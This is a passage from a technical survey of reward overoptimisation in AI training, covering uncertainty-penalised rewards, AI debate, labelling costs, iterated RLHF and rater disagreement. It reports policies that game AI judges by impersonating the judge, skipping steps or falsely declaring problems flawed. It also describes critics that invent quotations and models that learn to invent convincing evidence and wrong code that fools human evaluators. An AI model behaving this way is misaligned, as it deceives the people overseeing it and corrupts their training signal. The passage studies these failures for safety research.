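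Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, do without an ensemble. Just before a reward model gives its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a list of numbers, $e$. Zhang and colleagues estimate the margin of error from how unusual that list is:

$$u = b\,\sqrt{e^{\top} M^{-1} e}$$

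where $M$ summarises the lists for all the answers in the reward model's training data, and $b$ sets the overall level of caution. Suppose $e$ has just two numbers, one for prose and one for lists, and $M$ has the value 100 for prose and 4 for lists because the training data contained far more prose. With $b = 1$, a prose answer has a margin of 0.1 and a list has a margin of 0.5. If both receive a score of 0.9, the lower bounds are 0.8 and 0.4. The calculation adds little to the cost of running one reward model, though the theory behind it assumes an infinitely wide network.

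The training method AdvPO avoids assuming the worst about each output separately. Suppose a grader might overrate formal answers by 1 and underrate informal ones by 1, or the reverse. Subtracting a margin from each answer lowers both scores by 1, even though the grader cannot be overrating both kinds at once. AdvPO instead looks among the reward functions consistent with the data for the one that is worst for the policy as a whole. If the policy writes both kinds equally often, the two errors cancel out. AdvPO also compares the policy's reward with that of acceptable reference answers, which makes it less pessimistic.

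Zhang and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter policies and used GPT-4 and human labellers to judge the answers. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost. Most of the remaining comparisons were ties.

| AdvPO compared with | Dialogue: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75.0% / 18.0% |
| The same, with reference answers | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55.0% / 39.0% |
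| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models | 43.0% / 30.5% | 77.0% / 20.0% |
| Ensemble of five LoRA adapters | 65.5% / 19.0% | 84.0% / 16.0% |

On summaries, AdvPO's lead over ordinary training fell from 57 points to 16 when ordinary training also had the reference answers. Most of that lead therefore came from the reference answers, not from caution about uncertain rewards. The ensemble in the third row used smaller models to keep its total size similar to that of AdvPO's single reward model, so the table does not show that AdvPO beats an ensemble of full-sized models.

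PEPO has a different drawback: all of its versions have to run whenever the system writes an answer. Training takes little compute, because each version trains on only part of the data. If the versions disagree, the most exact method of generation also has to reject many attempts. In the example with answers A, C and D, it would need about three attempts per answer. PEPO also leaves the developer with several models and a rule for combining them, not a single model that can be trained further. Barla and colleagues therefore recommend it as a last step. It would not fit easily into self-play, where each round starts from the model that the previous round produced.

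### Setting the strength

Almost all these methods have a setting that controls how cautious they are, and the grader's score can't show which value is best. Researchers usually train several policies and keep the one with the highest true reward. Coste and colleagues chose their KL penalties this way, using the gold-standard grader in place of people, and *Correlated Proxies* reports results for the best penalty weight in each task. A developer without a gold-standard grader would have to collect the measurements that the AI grader was meant to replace.

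These measurements can take a lot of computation. To trace their best-of-n curves, Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored all 12.5 million with both kinds of grader. This took about 700 hours on A100 chips. Choosing a setting requires far fewer answers than tracing a full curve, but someone still has to judge each trained policy.

Some methods need less tuning. The minimum rule has no strength to set, although someone still has to choose the number of graders. Coste and colleagues found that adding a fourth grader helped a good deal but adding a fifth helped little. They also found that most reasonable weights for the variance rule worked about equally well. For quantilisers, Everitt and colleagues left open how an agent could adjust its threshold as it learns.

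*Correlated Proxies* offers a formula for the strength of its penalty, $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where σ is the standard deviation of the grader's scores on the reference policy's outputs and ρ is the correlation of those scores with true reward. The strength is about 0.31σ when ρ is 0.95 and about 0.87σ when ρ is 0.5. A developer could estimate ρ by having people score a few hundred of the reference policy's outputs. But the formula only aims to keep the policy from becoming worse than the reference policy, so it may not give the most improvement. The researchers tried a range of strengths.

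## Adding an opponent to help the judge

Conservative training limits how far a policy can exploit a judge's errors, but it doesn't make the judge better at spotting wrong answers. Debate is meant to improve the judge's verdicts. One copy of the policy, the solver, writes an answer, and another copy, the critic, attacks it. Their rewards sum to one, so the critic gets a higher reward when it persuades the judge to reject the answer.

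Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this kind of training with people as the judges. They describe it in the notation of complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Write $H = 1$ when the judge accepts. To earn full reward from a judge alone, a policy needs only

$$\exists x:\; H(q,x)=1$$

which means that some answer $x$ to question $q$ wins the judge's approval. A convincing wrong answer will do. With a critic, the condition becomes

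$$\exists x\;\forall y:\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

so the answer must win approval whatever critique $y$ the critic writes. One good critique is enough to defeat a convincing wrong answer. But correct answers also have to survive every critique, including dishonest ones. If the judge believes false objections, the critic can defeat everything.

### Why refuting should be easier than lying

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one of their examples, a debater claims that there are 80,000 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge cannot count them all, but the debater must also state how many are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those figures is wrong too. The opponent points to a wrong half, the debater splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about whether one particular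 number is prime. The judge only has to check some simple addition and test that number.

Irving and colleagues prove that if both sides play perfectly and have enough rounds, a judge limited to fast computations can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes finding the best move in a game of Go with a limit on turns. A judge who only checks a finished answer can settle problems in NP, where every correct answer has a proof that is quick to check. They call this an analogy, since nobody expects real models to play perfectly.

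The argument depends on the judge being able to settle the final disagreement fairly, but people who already believe a false claim may not change their minds. The debaters must also be about equally strong, or the stronger one could tell lies that the other cannot refute. Self-play helps here because both debaters share the same weights. Finally, both must be trying to win, but Kenton and colleagues point out that two models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge.

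Training also has to settle near an equilibrium, where neither debater gains by changing only its own strategy. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both debaters become honest and lose the ability to expose lies, so one of them starts lying again and wins.

Debate also assumes that the honest debater can do the necessary computation. In the prime-counting example, it must know the correct totals for very large ranges. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original framework let the honest debater simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed new rules under which the honest debater can win using a polynomial number of steps, even if a dishonest opponent uses exponentially many.

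Early experiments often gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Irving and colleagues used a judge that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it identified 59.4% of digits. When an honest program and a dishonest one took turns revealing pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews later work in which debaters quoted from a passage hidden from the judge. Debate helped the judge, but it helped less when the judge could read the passage too. A judge that grades answers during training usually sees the whole question and answer, so it needs more help with checking than with finding evidence.

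The first attempts to train language models as debaters also used reading comprehension. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, reported that self-play training made verdicts more accurate, although an earlier attempt had found no significant improvement. The debaters argued over two possible answers, and half the time they had to defend the wrong one. The experiment was mainly about the judge's accuracy, whereas reward hacking concerns what happens to the policy's own answers.

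### A policy trained with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues studied this question in August 2026, using competition-style mathematics problems. The policy was similar in ability to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The policy began slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems but soon overtook it. The researchers used an answer key only to measure results and, in a comparison run, to train the policy on verifiable rewards.

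| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate raised the peak by 2.1 points, and the answer key raised it by 4.7. Debate therefore recovered

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap. This percentage is less certain than the improvement itself, because the answer-key result comes from a single run. If that run had peaked one point higher, debate would have recovered 37% of the gap, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident. Their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

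The more important difference is that accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, but fell after the peak with the judge alone, even as the reward kept rising. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to find both peaks, but a developer training on essays or research plans would not have one. That developer would probably train past the peak without noticing, and would then lose more than two points by leaving out the critic.

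To measure reward hacking, the researchers tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the answer key, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{a\,(1-a)}}$$

Here TPR and FPR are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, $c$ is the share of answers that are correct, and $a$ is the share that the judge accepts. An MCC of 1 means perfect verdicts and 0 means no better than chance. A judge that accepts 36 of 40 correct answers and 12 of 60 wrong ones has an MCC of about 0.69. The MCC fell steadily during training against the judge alone, but remained stable for much longer with debate.

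The solver in the baseline run learned to write text that appeared to come from the judge or from an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this, and by 60% nearly all did. It also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with a critic still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but did not impersonate anyone.

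Such tricks spread easily because they work on many different questions. A solver that learns to pose as the judge can do so in any solution, while a method for one kind of equation helps only with similar equations. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, the policy learned to exploit the judge sooner, and the reward it gained this way carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did.

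Slower learning alone could have postponed reward hacking in the debate run. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. However, when they compared solvers and critics from different stages of training, they found that the critic had stopped improving after about a quarter of the run and the solver after about 40%. Both therefore had time to settle, and there was no sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared.

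### A weaker judge and an extra turn

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the policy learned to exploit this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With this rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of debate with the full-strength judge. The rebuttal had made no difference with the full-strength judge, whose verdicts had stayed reliable without it.

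In the transcripts with the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver responded with capital letters and accusations of its own. The judge's verdicts still improved, perhaps because the rebuttals drew its attention back to the mathematics.

Training also overrode an instruction telling the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy began much lower but recovered to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. The researchers consider this a mild test, since a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

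Simpler remedies failed. In one, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, but the policy learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline run. In another, the solver had to break its solution into short numbered steps, which should have made it easier to check, but accuracy reached a lower peak and then fell faster.

### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic also trains against the judge, so it can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to accept longer arguments. According to Kenton and colleagues, accuracy then collapsed. If the critic always wins, every solution earns the same reward, and the solver can't learn from it which solutions were correct.

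The researchers solved this by penalising critiques above a limit, which they set at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. They think a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless rules like this restrict it. The limit can also penalise valid critiques, because a subtle error in a long proof can take more than 150 words to explain.

Speaking second may add to the critic's advantage, because the critic can fit its attack to a solution that the solver can no longer change. Irving and colleagues measured a similar effect with the six-pixel judge, where the honest program won 87.4% of games when it moved first and 90.4% when it moved second. They suggested having both sides speak at once or playing each debate in both orders. They also considered giving the disadvantaged side a few extra points, as in Go. But extra points would make little difference when training compares each solution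 only with others to the same question, because a bonus given to every solution cancels out.

The critic was dishonest even with a word limit. It was prompted to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training but rarely by the end. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem was about real or complex numbers. Prompting it to argue against every solution led to the same behaviour. Kenton and colleagues accept a dishonest critic in principle, because they discard the critic after training and use only the solver's first answer. They worry that the critic might win debates with capital letters and talk of "catastrophic" flaws instead of real objections.

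The researchers also tried rewarding the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, which required the answer key, but progress was slow. When they instead rewarded the critic for classifying solutions itself, it learned to do so accurately. The critic could evidently recognise correct solutions, so the difficulty was persuading the judge.

A solver can improve even when its critic exploits the judge. Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of similar experiments that Wells and colleagues ran at about the same time. In the Wells experiments, the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly won with baseless objections.

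A calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose half the solutions are correct, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The critic then learns to bluster, and these rates fall to 20% and 5%. The judge's MCC drops from 0.61 to 0.23, but a correct solution still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. Training continues to favour correct solutions, though with a weaker signal. It is more dangerous when the solver exploits the judge, because that raises the reward for wrong solutions.

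The two studies also differed in how much their policies had left to learn. Wells and colleagues' policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, could already solve most of its problems, which came from the easier MATH collection. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. The model's accuracy gains may therefore have come partly from learning to work within that tight limit.

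### When a critique improves the verdict

Elasky and colleagues examined the judge's verdicts without training any models. In their version of debate, the critic could agree with the answer or dispute it. They compared this with consultancy, in which the model that wrote the answer defends it and nobody replies. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The table gives the change in the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

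| Debater and judge | Task | Change with debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

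The changes in the last two rows could easily be chance. The range for the third pair comes from two different judging prompts.

Where debate helped, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points, while its rate of rejecting correct answers hardly changed. For training, reducing wrong acceptances is more useful than reducing wrong rejections.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate works only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objection instead of simply accepting it. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critique to read. The importance of checking fits the earlier finding that judges accept far fewer wrong answers when they must first write down their own answer.

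With only five pairs, these conditions are hard to separate from general ability. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post updated in June 2026 to include mathematics, the same researchers write more simply that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of capability. This gives less reason to hope that debate will help very weak judges. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge did benefit, but they had weakened it by restricting its reasoning, so it may still have been more capable than a small model.

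Rebuttals made no measurable difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. In at least 94% of cases where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them. The critics had not been trained to win, so there may have been few false objections for a rebuttal to correct.

It is less clear whether the critic needs training. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested this with best-of-n selection in place of reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and weaker models acted as judges. On programming problems without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary prompted critic prevented the drop, and selecting the strongest critiques brought no clear further gain. Rebuttals helped with programming and logic puzzles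 but lowered accuracy on proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

Kenton and colleagues found the opposite with untrained critics. In their preliminary runs, a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. The results may differ because best-of-n can choose only among solutions that the model already writes, whereas a solver trained with reinforcement learning can learn new tricks that a frozen critic does not counter. Arcadia Alignment covered only 28 questions in its main experiment and acknowledges that training the critic might help if the solver were optimised more strongly.

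Other games give the second player a different job. Elasky and colleagues describe the prover-verifier games of Kirchner and colleagues (2024), which train a model to write solutions that a small verifier can evaluate. These games are meant to produce legible reasoning more than true conclusions. Prover-estimator debate, a related theoretical proposal, is designed to discourage persuasive arguments that are too tangled for a judge to assess. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tested it using reinforcement learning on long-context reasoning tasks with checkable answers, and reported misaligned incentives despite carefully matching the rewards to the theory. Researchers therefore still need to test what real players learn under a particular set of rules, even when they have a proof about ideal players.

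### What debate costs

Irving and colleagues expected judging to take a lot of human time, and suggested training a model to predict the judges' verdicts. Kenton and colleagues use an AI judge throughout, so nobody grades individual outputs, but training takes more computation. Debate took more training steps than the baseline to reach its peak, and part of each step went into training a critic that the developer later discards. Solver and critic may also interfere with each other's learning because they share weights, but separate weights would double the memory needed. After training, the policy answers without a debate, so it takes no more computation to run than any other.

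Experimenting with the rules is also expensive. Arcadia Alignment's method avoids full training runs but still needed about 52,500 model outputs, costing roughly $500, for each question with rebuttals. A developer might need to repeat these tests for each new kind of task, because the same rebuttal that helped with programs did harm with proofs.

In the arrangement that Kenton and colleagues describe, people still design the rules, audit the results and revise the rules when something goes wrong. This takes far less time than grading a million answers, but it requires a way to tell when something has gone wrong. The researchers knew that accuracy collapsed without a word limit because they had an answer key for every problem. For tasks without an answer key, they suggest using a more powerful judge that is kept out of training. The invented refusals that won full marks from gpt-oss-120b show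 that a stronger judge can be fooled by the same trick, so people would still need to read and grade some of the answers.

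## What human labels cost and how much they buy

Reading some of a policy's answers takes much less work than grading all of them. The 1,200-step runs by Liu and colleagues needed about 1.2 million grades if the batch size of 1,024 refers to answers, or about 9.8 million if it refers to prompts with eight answers each. Both readings are plausible, since the policy would go through its 117,000 training instructions about 1.3 times under the first and 10.5 times under the second. At a minute per grade, the grading would take people about 20,500 or 164,000 hours.

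Many answers take longer than a minute to check. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 readers through the freelancing site Upwork to judge answers about long passages. The readers had three minutes for each answer and earned $3 for a correct verdict or $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs, with ten minutes for each. They earned between $1 and $9, depending on whether they were right and how confident they were.

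The table applies these rates to 1.2 million grades. For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran their reasoning judges on 32 Nvidia A100 chips for about 120 hours. The last row uses an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip.

| Grader | Time per grade | Cost per grade | Total time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 3 minutes | $1.50 to $3 | 61,000 hours | $1.8 to $3.7 million |
| Programmer | 10 minutes | $1 to $9 | 205,000 hours | $1.2 to $11.1 million |
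| Reasoning judge | 11 chip-seconds | $0.006 | 3,840 chip-hours | $7,700 |

If the run needed 9.8 million grades, the human graders would cost eight times as much. The judge's total cost would stay the same, because it is calculated from the length of the run, and its cost per grade would fall below a tenth of a cent. The human costs also leave out recruitment and training, and doctors or lawyers would presumably charge more than students.

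Human grading would also slow training. Each step took about six minutes, including the time the policy spent writing its answers. At three minutes per answer, keeping up would take at least 512 people working around the clock for five days, or about 4,100 if the batch size counts prompts rather than answers.

### What a more careful judge costs

Each grade from an AI judge is cheap, but the cost rises quickly as developers try to make the judge more reliable. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge, each reasoning at a different length.

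| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement with gold-standard grader |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Raising the judge's effort from medium to high took nearly five times as many tokens and increased agreement by 3.3 points. Policies trained with the low-effort judge hacked their rewards more severely than those trained with the medium-effort judge, so a developer can't choose an effort level by token use alone.

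The judge also needs training. Based on the times Liu and colleagues report, a reasoning judge took roughly 800 to 1,500 chip-hours to train, not counting the gold-standard grader's labelling of its examples. Judging answers in pairs takes still more compute, since a group of eight answers contains 28 pairs. With the same chips, training took about six times as long, which would turn a five-day run into a month.

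Adding judges is a poor use of computation if they make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested nine frontier models from seven families on three sets of language questions, each with 100 human ratings per item. Together, the nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Under the standard formula for equally correlated votes, this implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which even an unlimited number of judges would provide only as much information as about 2.3 independent ones.

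Human labels can supply information that the judges lack, and a developer needs only enough of them to train a grader. The cost depends on how long those labels stay useful and how much improvement they can support.

### Why labels go stale

A label applies only to the outputs that someone looked at. Suppose people compare thousands of prose answers, and the policy then learns to answer in tables. The old labels are still correct, but they don't help the grader tell a good table from a bad one.

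The obvious remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the grader. Gao and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of it. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, used in place of people, picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new grader on these labels, then optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps. Most of their graders had only 70 million parameters.

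In the first round, the policy's gold-standard score collapsed below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200. When each round started from the original policy, the score stayed positive by the fourth round, even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Both the age and the number of the labels mattered. A grader trained only on the latest 1,000 labels did much better than the first-round grader, which was also trained on 1,000. Pooling the labels from all four rounds gave the best results, but training on a sample of the pool, kept to the same size as the latest set, was only slightly better than training on the latest labels alone.

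Wolf and colleagues also looked for ways to avoid training on an ever larger pool. Averaging the scores or the weights of graders from earlier rounds did no better than using the newest grader alone. With graders of 160 million parameters, taking the average or the lowest of their scores came close to pooling by the fourth round, but required running every past grader during training.

The best results also came from restarting with the original policy in every round. When training continued from the latest policy instead, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold-standard score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of the old and new weights gave steady improvement but did not rescue the worst runs. Restarting has a drawback for self-play, because it keeps the better grader but discards what the policy has learned.

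At the rates Wen and colleagues report for readers, 4,000 labels would cost between $6,000 and $12,000 and take 200 hours. That is a tiny fraction of the cost of grading every answer, though each round would have to wait for about 50 hours of human work. The experiment used very small models and does not show how many labels a policy would need if it were trained much further.

### How far a given number of labels can take a policy

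Aouad and colleagues address this question with a simple model. In a large collection of possible answers, the true rewards are independent and follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$, which represents how well labels carry over from one prompt to another. Someone compares $M$ pairs of answers, and the policy uses the results to pick a suitable answer to a new prompt. The policy's gain is its average true reward minus μ.

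The $M$ pairs contain at most $2M$ different answers. The labels give no information about any other answer, so picking an unlabelled one earns μ on average, which adds nothing to the gain. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of $Z$, where $Z$ is how far the best labelled answer that suits the prompt exceeds μ, or zero if none does.

To limit the average of $Z$, take any positive number $t$. The value of $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over all labelled, suitable answers, where $R_i$ is the true reward of answer $i$. There are at most $2pM$ such answers on average, and for a bell curve each term averages $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. This gives

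$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tZ}\right] \;\le\; 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \;\le\; (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

By Jensen's inequality, $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]}$ is never more than $\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[Z] \;\le\; \frac{\ln(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$. A policy with a KL budget of $K$ is also subject to the earlier limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Both limits apply, so

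$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The smaller of $K$ and $\ln(1+2pM)$ sets the limit. Extra labels help only once $K$ exceeds $\ln(1+2pM)$, at which point extra optimisation stops helping. To increase both quantities equally, a developer needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons for each additional unit of KL divergence, so the number of labels needed grows exponentially with how far training is meant to move the policy.

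Suppose $2pM$ is 10,000 and the KL budget is large enough that only the labels matter. The table shows how many more labels are needed to raise the limit.

| Limit on the gain | Increase | Required $2pM$ | Labels needed, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3σ | – | 10,000 | 1 |
| 4.7σ | 10% | 69,000 | 7 times |
| 5.4σ | 25% | 1.8 million | 180 times |
| 6.4σ | 50% | 1 billion | 100,000 times |
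| 8.6σ | 100% | 10¹⁶ | 1 trillion times |

No labelling budget could cover the last two rows. The first few thousand labels can be very valuable, but after that a developer would do better to make each label apply to more prompts or to change which outputs people label.

The formula is an upper limit, and Aouad and colleagues show that a real procedure can come fairly close to it. They choose about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compare every pair to get a complete ranking. If every answer suits every prompt and $M$ is 5,000, the procedure ranks 100 answers. The best of these is about 2.5σ above average, and the limit is 4.3σ. As $M$ grows, the limit is at most about 1.4 times the procedure's gain. The same limit holds when the labels contain random errors, but the procedure then gains less from the same number of comparisons.

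The proof assumes that someone chooses all the pairs in advance, without knowing the rewards or the prompt. Labels collected during training break this assumption, because each round's pairs depend on how earlier labels changed the policy. In the example with 5,000 comparisons, a knockout tournament can find the best of 5,001 answers by comparing winners with winners, which gives a gain of about 3.7σ instead of 2.5σ. Aouad and colleagues leave the general case of adaptive labelling to future work, so their result doesn't limit what iterated retraining can achieve.

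### How well the formula fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained graders of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each grader selected the best of n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and the researchers recorded the highest gold-standard score achieved at any n.

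They fitted this peak with a constant plus a multiple of some function of $M$. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean a perfect fit. For the smallest grader with error-free labels, the results were as follows:

| Function of $M$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\ln M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out a gain proportional to the number of labels or its square root. The evidence for $\sqrt{\ln M}$ over $\ln M$ is weaker. With the two larger graders and error-free labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted significantly better. With the smallest grader and labels that included random errors, the plain logarithm fitted slightly better, but the difference could be chance. If the gain were proportional to the plain logarithm, doubling it from $2pM = 10{,}000$ would still require 10,000 times as many labels ($2pM = 10^8$ instead of $10^{16}$).

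The experiment supports the shape of the curve more than the exact figures in the table of limits, since the fitted constant has no counterpart in the theorem. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, always with 300 pairs per prompt, so the results don't show the effect of labelling more answers to the same prompt. They selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, rather than training policies. They also used the gold-standard grader to choose the stopping point for each curve, so a developer without one might gain less from the same labels.

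### When raters disagree

Both the experiments with reward models and the theory treat true reward as a single number, but people often disagree about which answer is better, even when they judge carefully. If 60% of people find a comment offensive, a randomly chosen rater will call it offensive 60% of the time, and a majority of five raters will do so about 68% of the time. Five raters are too few to distinguish a 60% split from near-unanimity with much confidence, because the standard error of the estimated share is about 22 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points takes 24 raters.

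A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more items and more raters per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied this choice for tests that compare two AI models. They built a simulator from real ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness and other qualities, and looked for the cheapest combination that reliably detected a difference between the models. For every dataset, a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough for at least one measure of performance. The cheapest combination almost always had more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, point out that most researchers use between one and five.

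The best way to divide ratings between items and raters depends on what the test measures. According to Korn and Welty, more items help most when the aim is to match the majority's verdict, while more raters help most when it is to capture the range of opinion. This may explain an apparent conflict with *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), which found that one rating for each document gave more stable results than two ratings for half as many documents. That study had only three ratings per item, so it could not test the larger groups that Pandita and colleagues recommend. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than fewer ratings each on more items.

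Raters' individual habits can further raise the best number of raters per item. Some raters are strict about everything, so their errors on different items are related. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for such habits, the best number rose from 40 to 100 for a set of chatbot safety ratings and from 9 to 20 for a set of toxicity ratings.

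These studies looked at labels for testing models, and the best choice for training a grader may be different. In the formula from Aouad and colleagues, the limit depends on how many different answers appear in the comparisons, and asking more people about the same pair doesn't raise it. A training budget is therefore probably better spent on new pairs, while a budget for checking a judge on contested questions is better spent on repeated ratings of the same items.

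### Wrong answers that persuade people

Wrong answers that persuade most people are harder to detect than disagreement between raters, which is visible in the ratings. Training on human approval might produce more of these wrong answers. Wen and colleagues tested this with two kinds of task. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs.

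Training used automated rewards instead of human grades. For the questions, the reward came from a model trained either on human judgements of similar arguments or, in a more general version, on users' choices between chatbot answers. For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.59 against 0.63).

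The researchers then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but people approved of them more often. The false-positive rates below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Change in approval | People's error rate | People's false-positive rate |
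|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on programs written after training, so they had not become careless. The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. A model that Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself misled people much less often.

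Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) later reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and cast doubt on how realistic the experiment was. They found that the training program cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the story. Neither the reward model nor the model being trained could usually tell which answer was right, so training could reward little except a persuasive style. On the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short.

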